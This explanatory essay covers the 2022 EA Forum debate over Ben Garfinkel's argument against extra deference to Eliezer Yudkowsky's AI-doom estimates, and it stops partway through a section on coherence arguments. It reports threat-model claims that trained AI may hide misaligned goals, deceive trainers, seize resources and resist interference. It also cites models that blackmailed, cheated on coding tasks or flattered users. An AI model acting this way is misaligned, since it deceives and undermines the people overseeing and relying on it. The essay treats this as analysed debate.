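# Arguments or track record: the replies to Ben Garfinkel on deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI risk

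## What Garfinkel argued, and why he wrote it

In June 2022 a dispute began on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum over how far people should trust Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger from artificial intelligence (AI). Yudkowsky thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them regard AI as a threat to human survival. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, reviewed some of Yudkowsky's past forecasts and argued that, because of them, his estimate deserves no more weight than those of other informed people. Several commenters disagreed, some sharply, and Garfinkel replied to many of them.

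Yudkowsky has written about AI risk for more than twenty years. In 2000 he founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI, on its page *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, counts him among the founding researchers of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage the technology. He is now executive director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to its *Team* page, and the Oxford Martin School's profile *Ben Garfinkel* lists how to forecast risks from technology among his research subjects.

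### Yudkowsky's two texts of 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, announcing a new "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI. The date left some readers unsure whether he meant it. Writing for MIRI, Bensinger (2022) explained in *July 2022 Newsletter* that the title was silly because of the date, but that the body was an "entirely non-joking" account of Yudkowsky's views. Yudkowsky believed that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so close to zero that doubling it would still leave it close to zero. He thought people should keep trying to improve the odds without expecting to win. The essay thus made public an extreme credence (the probability a person assigns to a claim).

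In June, Yudkowsky (2022) gave his detailed reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, would be lethal on the present course. He said he would settle for a powerful AGI that did one vital task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought ordinary science would solve the problem of making AGI safe if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

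Yudkowsky's central complaint is that there will be no retries, which he saw as the source of most of the danger. Engineers usually learn from failures, and they can learn a good deal from weak AI systems that fail harmlessly. But a system strong enough to kill everyone has to be safe the first time anyone runs it at that strength, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to correct it.

Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting it until its outputs score well on a loss function, a formula that measures error. Yudkowsky also argued that a system can learn to score well without acquiring the goal that the formula expresses, and that it may then pursue something else when its circumstances change. He cited human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people solely to pass on their genes, but people later invented contraception.

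He also concluded from this that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct goals that match the developers' wishes in every training case and diverge only elsewhere. So the system will still be skilled in unfamiliar situations, but it may not still behave well.

All three are object-level arguments, meaning that they address whether advanced AI will cause catastrophe and leave aside who is credible. A reader can consider whether training resembles natural selection without knowing who drew the comparison. Yet *AGI Ruin* also makes claims about its author's standing, which readers cannot assess by reasoning about how AI is trained. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked these problems out without prompting from anyone, and that humanity had "only one gamepiece" capable of producing such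 a list. He also granted that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken.

### The argument

Garfinkel argued that when people estimate AI risk, they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than they would to any other smart person who has thought about the subject at length. Deferring to someone here means moving one's own belief towards theirs because they hold it, beyond what their arguments alone would justify. This thesis leaves open what the right estimate is. In a footnote, Garfinkel suggested that people might do better to rely on the average view of smart people who have given the subject reasonable time. He thought even this was far from ideal, since some of those people deserve more weight than others, and since the people who choose to study AI risk may be those already inclined to think it high.

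The reasoning goes as follows:

1. People form their views of AI risk partly by deference, and Yudkowsky is one of those to whom they defer.
2. How much deference someone deserves depends on how reliable their judgement is. Their track record bears on that: it consists of their past predictions and judgements, taken as evidence of how reliable their present ones are.
3. Yudkowsky's track record on technological risk is at best fairly mixed, and it shows some tendency towards dramatic views and excessive confidence.
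4. This record at least offsets the two obvious reasons for giving him extra weight, namely that he has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and that he developed many of the early arguments.
5. His estimate therefore earns no more weight than the estimates of other smart people who have studied the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel still thought deference was natural and rational, especially for newcomers. He later explained that if he had ten hours to form a view on some application of nanotechnology, he would not want to ignore people who had already thought about it, and that learning the chemistry himself would be a poor use of the time.

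Garfinkel's best evidence for the first premise was the response to "Death with Dignity". In his reflections after the discussion, he observed that the essay had caused a great stir without significant new arguments, and he could not imagine it causing nearly as much if someone else had written it. He inferred that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the reasons he gives for them. That is plausible, but in the essay the co-founder of an institute devoted to alignment also announced that he expected the whole effort to fail, which could disturb even readers who put no special trust in his probability estimates. Garfinkel's other evidence was what he had heard in the community, including the opinion that Yudkowsky is virtually the only person able to think clearly about alignment. He also suspected "deference cascades", in which people adopt the view of someone who adopted it from Yudkowsky.

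The third premise rests on six examples. Garfinkel called the first two fairly clear-cut, the next three disputable and the last "somewhat meta":

- a forecast, which Yudkowsky held until at least 1999, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction;
- his belief in 2001 that his small team could build a transhuman AI, probably by about 2008 or 2010;
- his confidence in 2008 that AI would advance in a sudden, local leap that needed little computing power;
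- his treatment of the early arguments for AI risk as close to decisive;
- his reliance on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about rational choice;
- his failure, so far as Garfinkel knew, to acknowledge this mixed record in public.

### What Garfinkel granted

Garfinkel hedged the post a good deal. He said in a heading that he had cherry-picked the examples, and added that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression of Yudkowsky. He had not read, or not recently reread, all of the long works he was summarising, and Yudkowsky had not had time to check the draft. Garfinkel thought there was around a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He did not claim that his own record was better.

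Garfinkel normally disapproves of cherry-picking, even when the writer admits to it. He hoped it was fair here because Yudkowsky already commands great respect and often draws attention to his own successes. Jotto (2022) had made a related complaint shortly before, in a post titled *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto quoted Yudkowsky's claim to have come off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about the speed of AI progress, and objected that such claims are opinions formed after the event. Jotto argued that a real forecasting record needs enough unambiguous predictions, registered in advance with probabilities attached. This supports Garfinkel's point that Yudkowsky has no record to boast of. It is also a problem for Garfinkel's argument, because a claim too vague to count as a success is hard to count as a failure, and some of his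 six examples are that vague.

Garfinkel gave Yudkowsky more credit than the post's title might suggest. He said that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference, has often warned against deferring too much, and has spent a huge amount of time explaining his views so that others can evaluate them. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading. He also noted that many other experts are very concerned about misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human interests), and thought it plausible that this risk deserves more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival.

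Garfinkel estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century, meaning the chance of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He added that his views were volatile and that such a number is "still extremely high". Yudkowsky's estimate is higher by a factor of roughly twenty or more. Both think AI might destroy humanity, but a newcomer who takes the midpoint of their estimates will have a quite different view of the risk from one who adopts either.

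### Why he thought the number mattered

Garfinkel was worried about the practical effects of greatly overestimating the probability of doom. He argued that people in the field who do this will neglect other dangers, including other existential risks from AI, and will suffer anxiety and alienation. Outsiders may come to see them as irrational, cultish or even threatening, which would make it harder to recruit and keep capable people. He also thought that stating very high probabilities without a strong and clear justification leads some listeners to dismiss the whole concern, though he insisted that nobody should misstate their real level of worry for appearances' sake. In his later reflections he added the less likely risk that someone who believes everyone is about to die might do something drastic and harmful.

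Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that the community had largely settled that question. He said people still had to work out whether the risk of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%, and that they needed good probabilities to do so.

As Garfinkel acknowledged, these harms follow only if the high estimate is wrong. They explain why someone would want to check how reliable Yudkowsky is, but they are not evidence that he is unreliable. An estimate that was far too low would also do harm, which Garfinkel does not weigh against these harms in the post. He said explicitly that he was mostly not engaging with the arguments for AI risk, and that nothing he had written implied people should not be alarmed.

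### How he came to write it, and what he took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long comment on what he had got right and wrong. He called it a significant oversight that he had not explained in the post where the examples came from, because readers need to know that to judge how representative the examples are.

A few years earlier, Garfinkel had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions to learn the intellectual history of the field. He concluded that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, that the older beliefs had proved false, and that the ones still open looked overconfident in hindsight. Yet he kept encountering the opinion that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record. He wrote some notes on the discrepancy and left them alone until "Death with Dignity" appeared. He thought that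 essay was wrong and would be very damaging if the community widely adopted its outlook.

Garfinkel first meant to argue that the examples were the "animating predictions" of each period of Yudkowsky's working life, and he chose the ones that came to mind immediately. He then realised that he could not defend this claim, because the category was vague and the examples he remembered were very plausibly a biased sample. He might well have found examples in Yudkowsky's favour if he had thought longer. He did not want to spend the time on a thorough accounting, so he kept the examples, dropped the stronger claim that they were representative, and labelled them cherry-picked.

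Garfinkel conceded the most on the fourth premise. In the post, he gives reasons for giving Yudkowsky extra weight and then describes the record that counts against doing so, but he does little to weigh one against the other. He agreed that a reader could fairly call the central thesis "importantly under-supported". He wrote that he should either have defended it properly or have presented the post merely as "some evidence about the reliability of Yudkowsky's risk estimates". He kept the third premise. He still held that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the track records of influential intellectuals in public.

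Because Garfinkel didn't defend the fourth premise, a reader can accept everything he reported about the old forecasts and still think that Yudkowsky's estimate deserves extra weight. Even Van der Merwe and Stafforini, who broadly agreed with Garfinkel's conclusions in *Future Matters #3*, a newsletter on the long-term future, and suspected that a more systematic study would support them, found some of the objections plausible, especially those to his method. Critics raised three kinds of objection: that people should judge Yudkowsky's present claims on their arguments, that his old forecasts prove little about those claims, and that in a new field originality matters more than accurate probabilities.

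## Whether arguments can be judged apart from the person who makes them

One commenter on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* objected to the whole idea of the post. Yudkowsky had explained at length why he expects AI to kill everyone, so critics could point out the mistakes in his reasoning. The commenter believed there were two or three serious ones. The commenter considered attacking Yudkowsky's general credibility instead to be "logical rudeness", a LessWrong term for ways of evading an argument.

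### The exchange with Garfinkel

Garfinkel agreed that analysing arguments is more useful overall than analysing people's records. He had published several critiques of the arguments for AI risk and had never written a post like this one. But he said that people do defer in practice, and he thought newcomers should. Even people who don't intend to defer, he said, tend to absorb the views of those they respect.

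The commenter then said that in a community where attacks on credibility are normal, people who want to make an argument have to worry about whether their past entitles them to a hearing. Someone else in the thread said that people whose speculative ideas fail have already lost time and usually money, and that fewer people will try anything speculative if others also dismiss their next idea because of the failure. This second commenter was surprised that the forum's rules allowed the post. Another user replied that prohibiting such posts would harm the community more than publishing them.

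Garfinkel held a weaker version of the first commenter's view. He would take it as a bad sign if the most engaged people discussed track records more than about a fifth as much as object-level arguments. For less engaged people, he thought track records could deserve more attention than the arguments. In his nanotechnology example, he might spend most of the ten hours finding out what different people believed and how much weight each deserved. He later explained that he had written the post for people who had followed the AI risk debate a little but not deeply, which he thought described most of the community concerned with existential risk. He added that he might not have made the intended audience clear enough. He said track records should matter less to people the more they had studied the arguments.

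Others defended Garfinkel more strongly. One said that people have to decide whom to listen to because a lifetime is far too short to examine all the important knowledge. Another argued that people already use expert estimates in place of arguments, so criticising an expert's estimate amounts to an object-level argument. This commenter's example was that people put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six because the philosopher Toby Ord does.

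Discrediting a forecaster doesn't show that his forecast is wrong. If someone showed that Ord was a poor forecaster, people who had accepted his risk estimate on trust would lose their reason for accepting it, but they would have no new reason to think the real risk was higher or lower. Similarly, Yudkowsky's failed forecasts may give people a reason not to adopt his near-certainty of doom, but they can't show that he is wrong about how AI systems acquire goals. Even if he were proven to exaggerate habitually, his alarm would only be uninformative, leaving readers with whatever they believed before they heard it.

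### Yudkowsky's own principle

Yudkowsky himself wrote the best defence of the commenter's position fifteen years earlier, in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives reasons, a listener sensibly believes the geologist. If both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at most a minor advantage. By contrast, when two speakers have equal credentials but one argues well and the other badly, the listener should still find the first much more believable.

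He explained the difference with a garden sprinkler. The pavement is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on, and the sprinkler is on for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90%, and the fact that it is night no longer matters, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

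Yudkowsky thought that truth, arguments and expert belief form a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts come to believe the claims because of those arguments. Let H be the claim, A the argument for it and E the fact that an expert believes it. Then

P(H | A, E) = P(H | A)

In words, once someone fully knows the argument, the expert's belief does not change the probability of the claim. By this reasoning, a reader of *AGI Ruin* who fully understood its comparison between training and natural selection could ignore all six of Garfinkel's examples when judging that comparison.

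Yudkowsky held that an argument can be judged apart from the person who makes it only if the listener can follow it and it includes everything the speaker relied on. He also admitted that authority still counts for something in practice, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and because some steps depend on intuitions that take decades to acquire. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than to the same statement from himself. But when he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to settle the matter despite Jaynes's greater authority.

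The condition about following the argument is hard to meet. Readers don't observe directly whether an argument is sound. They observe only whether they have found a flaw in it. The following illustration comes from nobody in the dispute, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that sound arguments never look flawed, and that a reader catches a share *c* of the unsound ones. Before reading, the reader gives the argument a probability *p* of being sound, based on trust in its author. The reader then finds no flaw. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the argument is sound is now

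p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

| Share of unsound arguments the reader catches | Result if prior trust was 0.5 | Result if prior trust was 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the trusting reader and the distrustful one each have a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, they are about as far apart after reading as before. At 95%, the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.12, and it closes only if they never miss a flaw. Readers who are weak at checking arguments therefore still depend heavily on the author's track record, while those who are very good at it depend on it less.

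An exchange in the thread gives some evidence about how well people can check arguments on AI risk. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that Yudkowsky had found recent arguments by Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, obviously invalid. Someone asked in reply whether Yudkowsky had generally been able to convince Christiano of such errors. If the flaws are real and Christiano still can't see them, a specialist can miss flaws even when a critic points them out. If they aren't real, Yudkowsky is seeing flaws in sound arguments, which the illustration assumed never happens. A newcomer has little reason to expect to judge these arguments better than the two of them.

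### What a novice can use instead

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, described a friend who complained that people lack the skill of believing arguments. The friend wanted people to accept a conclusion whenever they met a valid argument for it. Alexander at first agreed, but a few hours later decided that this would be a terrible idea. He was confident that he could out-argue an average uneducated person. Someone who loses to every skilled debater catches almost no unsound arguments, so finding an argument flawless gives them almost no evidence that it is sound. They do better to keep their earlier belief or to ask who is trustworthy.

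In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman took up that second problem, how a layperson should choose between rival experts. He proposed five kinds of evidence. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, a paper on expertise, lists them as the arguments on each side, the agreement among experts, independent evidence that someone is an expert, signs of bias or personal investment, and track record. The paper's thesis is that these work well in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, where researchers share a dominant framework, but become unusable in fields without one.

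AI alignment looks like a field of the second sort. Its experts disagree widely about the size of the risk, so a novice can't go with the consensus. Yudkowsky lacks traditional credentials, though Garfinkel thought some people held this against him too much. Most people who work on AI risk have some personal stake in believing it is serious. Track record is a more promising guide, because anyone can see whether a forecast event happened without following the reasoning behind the forecast.

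But only Garfinkel's first two examples, on nanotechnology and on building AI by about 2010, are that simple. To count Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments as a mistake, for example, a novice has to judge whether those arguments work. People turn to track records because they can't make such judgements. So "unusable" is a fair description of much of the list, though it is too harsh for the clear forecasts.

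### Whether the arguments did the persuading

Another commenter on the post thought Garfinkel had overlooked a simpler explanation of Yudkowsky's influence, which was that his good arguments had changed people's minds. Even old arguments would have been new to many readers. Bensinger added that "Death with Dignity" had followed hundreds of thousands of words by Yudkowsky on the difficulty of alignment, in conversations that MIRI published in late 2021. He thought it was wrong to say that people took the essay seriously out of deference alone. A sceptic asked how many people who shared Yudkowsky's views had read these conversations, which were very long and had no summaries.

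Reputation also affects what people read. One commenter would probably have ignored a post called "AGI Ruin" by an unknown author, but read Yudkowsky's carefully, mostly because of his track record and his skill as a writer. A reader who chooses an essay for its author's name may still judge it strictly, so the choice isn't deference, but it can bias the reader's conclusions. Someone who reads 43 points by a famous pessimist and nothing by an obscure optimist will probably become more pessimistic, even if they take nothing on trust.

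Another comment in the thread described a subtler kind of deference, in which people read the arguments on both sides but let Yudkowsky weigh them, because of his status, his confidence or his references to complicated models that he often doesn't explain. They may not notice that they are deferring. The trusting reader in the illustration who ends at 0.59 may well feel persuaded by the argument, despite having had most of that confidence before reading it.

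The commenters argued from personal experience, some of which supported Garfinkel. One newcomer had wondered why so few people challenged the confident predictions of doom, and had attributed this to reverence for Yudkowsky. Another person, who did not work on AI risk and had always deferred heavily, found the post very helpful. So Garfinkel's intended readers do exist, but two comments can't show how common they are.

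### What specialists should do

Bensinger gave another reason to keep the discussion on the arguments. He wrote in the thread that many participants were among the leading experts on AI risk, that much of the field's progress was happening on forums like this one, and that others would later rely on what they worked out. He compared them to investors, whose market becomes less efficient if they all overestimate its efficiency and stop trying to beat it. Likewise, the combined forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, would become less accurate if researchers stopped discussing AI and debated whom to trust.

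He was right that an average of many forecasts is only as good as the independent thinking behind it. A hundred forecasters who copy one person contribute a single opinion. But this is advice for forecasters. An outsider using their forecasts still has to decide whether everyone's opinion should count equally, which is the question Garfinkel was trying to answer.

Bensinger also wanted people to discuss track records openly, including Yudkowsky's. He strongly disagreed with those who would never do so in public, because the quality of Yudkowsky's reasoning matters to what many people conclude about AI, and he preferred a bad discussion to none. He thought people deferred far too much to Yudkowsky because they deferred too much to everybody, and that Yudkowsky should get a relatively large share of a much smaller total amount of deference. He disliked that Garfinkel's post treated several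 disputed claims as errors and drew conclusions about Yudkowsky from them without first establishing that they were errors.

Several people, including Garfinkel, recommended Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" as a different response to *AGI Ruin*, one that goes point by point. One commenter noted that Christiano agrees with much of what Yudkowsky believes about the importance and urgency of AI safety. The two differ over takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI. Another commenter said Yudkowsky expects it to take weeks to months, while Christiano expects several years.

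This disagreement bears on Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no retries. If takeoff takes years, developers may be able to learn from dangerous systems that they can still stop. Readers could not learn this from a list of failed forecasts, but they still have to decide whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right about takeoff. Garfinkel said that Christiano's post was more useful than his own, but that people should discuss track records as well as arguments.

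### The dispute over the 2025 book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, presented their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book, put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, and criticised Yudkowsky and Soares as overconfident. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that this misunderstood the book. He said its thesis is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, and that how confident to be in that thesis is a separate question. He considered it an ad hominem to criticise the two for their confidence.

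Harms added that a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as its authors would probably be making an error, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial topic from a single book, and this one was deliberately short. The authors' pessimism came from many years of searching for solutions and finding none.

That is a reasonable defence of the book, but it supports Garfinkel on how much to trust Yudkowsky's number. The screening-off principle applies only if the argument includes everything the speaker relied on. If the authors' confidence rests on years of work that a short book can't convey, readers can't check that confidence by reading the book. They can adopt it only by trusting the authors' judgement of what those years showed, which makes the past reliability of that judgement relevant.

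Most of Harms's reply was about the arguments themselves. The reviewer had reached 2.6% by multiplying the probabilities of five stages leading to disaster. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to prevent catastrophic misalignment, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then defeat humanity. Harms objected that people can make almost anything look improbable this way, because they tend to give each stage a middling probability and overlook other routes to the same result. The reviewer acknowledged some errors and Harms added a note admitting that he might have misread what the reviewer meant by training on human feedback, but neither correction depended on anyone's forecasting record.

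Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave them too little to check. They thought a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives should make testable predictions about existing systems, though they didn't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. The book's online supplement had listed cases of AI models that blackmailed, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, as evidence that training produces alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that all this behaviour was distinctly human.

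Barnett and colleagues also criticized the analogy with evolution. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network. They concluded that developers can predict the results of training much better than anyone could have predicted the results of evolution.

A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the essay responded to the demand for empirical evidence with a link to LessWrong's page on logical rudeness, a charge Garfinkel had faced three years earlier. Another pointed out that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are very capable. If a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry that a future AI will do it, even if present ones can't. These are good replies to anyone who thinks only experiments count, but they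 are less effective against Barnett and colleagues, who had also answered the theoretical argument.

When an argument predicts little until AI is very capable, most people can test it only by looking for flaws, and they may be bad at finding them. They will then want other evidence of whether the people making the argument reason well. In an essay about the weakness of the book's arguments, Barnett and colleagues also cited its authors' track record. They wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way.

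## What old forecasts show about present claims

Garfinkel's two clearest examples were Yudkowsky's forecasts about nanotechnology and about building a transhuman AI. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he last revised his essay on molecular nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom. He considered deliberate misuse virtually certain and thought the technology could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. He forecast that his own team would build a transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010.

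Both forecasts failed. Nobody had built such nanotechnology by 2010, and nobody has since. The year 2020 passed without a transhuman AI, and the far more capable systems of late 2026 came from large companies that train neural networks on vast amounts of data, rather than from a small team with a new theory of intelligence. Still, one commenter pointed out that in 1999 Yudkowsky had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself past human level, when almost everyone else would have dismissed the question. Progress since 2020 makes that guess look closer than it did when Garfinkel wrote. Yudkowsky's larger mistake was thinking that his institute knew how to build such a system.

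### Whether a twenty-year-old's forecasts still count

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that citing these forecasts was like digging up someone's school essay on communism. He himself had believed at school that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode within a year. He noted that Yudkowsky had disowned his early writing and had asked visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Habryka also thought the AI forecast was modest, because it gave the date as "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, and he read the range as something like a 70% interval.

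But the hedge applied only to the date. Garfinkel also cited signs of confidence about the method. In 2001 the institute announced Flare, a programming language for building AI, and said it expected the language to solve problems that no other realistically could. In 2005 Yudkowsky told prospective recruits that his current theory of AI might let the project succeed with only a few brilliant people. He was by then in his mid-twenties, so his youth is less of an excuse for this claim than for the nanotechnology essay.

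Bensinger defended the content of the nanotechnology forecast. Yudkowsky's date was only a little earlier than those of Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject, who had predicted about 2013 to 2015. Bensinger also thought the danger was real, because a technology that can build any structure can build weapons, and some people would want to use them. He didn't think Drexler's error excused Yudkowsky's, and he accepted the forecast as evidence that Yudkowsky may generally expect new technologies too early. But he doubted that this tendency had lasted. He suspected that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky would have given later dates for AI than other effective altruists who worried about it.

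Garfinkel rejected the comparison with a school essay because very few people of that age conclude that an emerging technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it and spend years of their careers on the task. Bensinger replied that this reflected well on Yudkowsky, since it is much worse to hold an unusual belief and do nothing about it. Acting on the belief is a reason to admire him, but it also supports Garfinkel's argument, because a forecast that someone spends years acting on is better evidence of their judgement than a passing opinion.

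Garfinkel thought the old forecast mattered mainly because it was so similar to the present one. In both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The similarity is only partial, however. Yudkowsky predicted both when nanotechnology would arrive and what it would do. The date was wrong, but the technology never arrived, so the second prediction was never tested. The failed forecast is therefore a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's dates, and a weaker reason to discount his view of what a superintelligent AI would do, which is the main subject of *AGI Ruin*.

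One commenter argued that humanity's survival shouldn't count against Yudkowsky, because nobody would have been left to observe extinction. Another answered with a story about two captives. One, Eli, is 99% sure that a device in the room is a bomb with an even chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours later nothing has happened, and Eli says he is pretty sure there is a bomb in the light fixture too. His friend has good reason to doubt him, because a real bomb would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of not exploding in even the first ten minutes. By then, Eli's confidence should have dropped from 99% to about 9%.

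The first commenter conceded but was still uneasy that Eli could never have won a bet on the bomb, since he would have been dead. This does make it hard to bet on doom. But as 2010 approached, people could see that nobody was close to building nanotechnology, without inferring anything from their own survival.

### Whether Yudkowsky learned from the misses

Several commenters under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disagreed about what disowning a forecast achieves. One replied to Habryka that it doesn't remove a bad prediction from someone's record. Another thought that the forecasts being twenty years old was a good reason to discount them, but that disowning them after they had failed was a bad reason, since anybody could do that. Habryka answered that people should trust a forecaster more if he has visibly learned from his mistakes than if he says he was unlucky and would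 predict the same again.

Garfinkel agreed that this was the right test and doubted that Yudkowsky had passed it. He had looked for a text in which Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology episode taught him about forecasting extinction from AI. He found none, though he said he might have missed one. Bensinger pointed to a 20,000-word series by Yudkowsky about his early errors, with titles such as "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", and asked which mistake Yudkowsky had left out. Garfinkel had already addressed this writing in his post. He remembered it as mainly about why Yudkowsky had taken so long to become extremely worried about misaligned AI. If so, Yudkowsky concluded that he should have been more alarmed, and that lesson would not correct a tendency to overestimate danger.

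Habryka also quoted a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky described his 1999 dates as the work of "a certain teenaged futurist". Yudkowsky wrote that the young man had been plainly wrong and had noticed it, and that this was healthier than avoiding embarrassment with vague predictions. Habryka took this as a straightforward admission. In the passage, Yudkowsky does admit the error about dates, but he doesn't mention any change in how he judges whether a technology will be fatal.

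Habryka had a better answer to the rest of Garfinkel's sixth example, the charge that Yudkowsky had never acknowledged his mixed record. Yudkowsky still believes what he said in the three disputed cases, so critics can argue that he is wrong about them, but they can't fairly fault him for not admitting errors he doesn't think he made.

### The debate with Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which a small team gains some deep insights and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, and the AI then improves very rapidly. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and of "content", roughly what people now call data. When Hanson mentioned economic growth by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded wrong except for the last stage,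 after the AI had nanotechnology.

Garfinkel thought even this was extreme and that the arguments for it were weak. One argument was that a person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte. He found it quite plausible that about ten million lines of code would be enough to train a system with human abilities. But a short program can still need enormous computing power to run, so the size of the genome doesn't show that a small team could build such a system without that power.

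Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, was amazed that anyone thought the past decade had vindicated Hanson. Modern AI systems use simple, general designs that take a few dozen lines of code, and a single design can replace the specialised methods of whole fields. Gwern thought this was close to what Yudkowsky had expected and far from the many separate, expert-built models that Hanson favoured. He also denied that the success of neural networks had refuted Yudkowsky's early technical work, because Yudkowsky had never said such methods couldn't work, only that they would be extremely dangerous when they did.

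Garfinkel accepted that Hanson had made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, but still thought Hanson was closer to the truth about computing power and data. He also pointed out that nobody had built anything significant on the early technical work in the next decade and a half, although Yudkowsky had expected its successor to let a small group create AGI.

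Habryka cited Paul Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano corrected him in the thread, saying he had made that claim only about Hanson's dates for AI and had also listed several ways events looked more like Hanson's picture, especially how gradual and widespread progress had been. Christiano mostly agreed with Garfinkel about this example, and Habryka amended his comment. Christiano added that neither debater had been at all concrete about the speed of takeoff, which makes that part of the debate hard to score.

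The claim about computing power is easier to judge, and by late 2026 it looks wrong. The leading developers train their models in huge data centres, and several of them compete with systems of similar ability. Even Bensinger, who thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson overall, said in 2022 that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing power AGI was likely to need. Yudkowsky's claim about a sudden jump is still open, because it concerns what happens once an AI can greatly improve itself.

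### The early arguments and coherence

Garfinkel's fourth example was that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50% by the early 2010s, based on arguments that still had important gaps. He thought most of them relied on a fast takeoff, which many researchers had since come to doubt. Habryka replied that the arguments were tight, that 50% had probably been too low, and that it hardly mattered whether takeoff lasted a week or a year. Garfinkel then quoted a list of premises that Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016, which included rapid gains in capability. Habryka agreed that the case assumed a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years, so the two disagreed partly about what "fast" means. He also agreed that five or more years at roughly human level would change the situation a good deal.

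After the discussion, Garfinkel restated his claim more narrowly. He said it had been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many possible counterarguments. He did not claim there was now a consensus against it. Bensinger rejected even this version. He thought the historical power of general intelligence and the well-known flaws of human thinking had always been enough to justify high confidence.

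The fifth example is the coherence arguments, which start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Some people infer that a very intelligent AI will behave like a single-minded maximiser, and will therefore seize resources and resist anyone who interferes.

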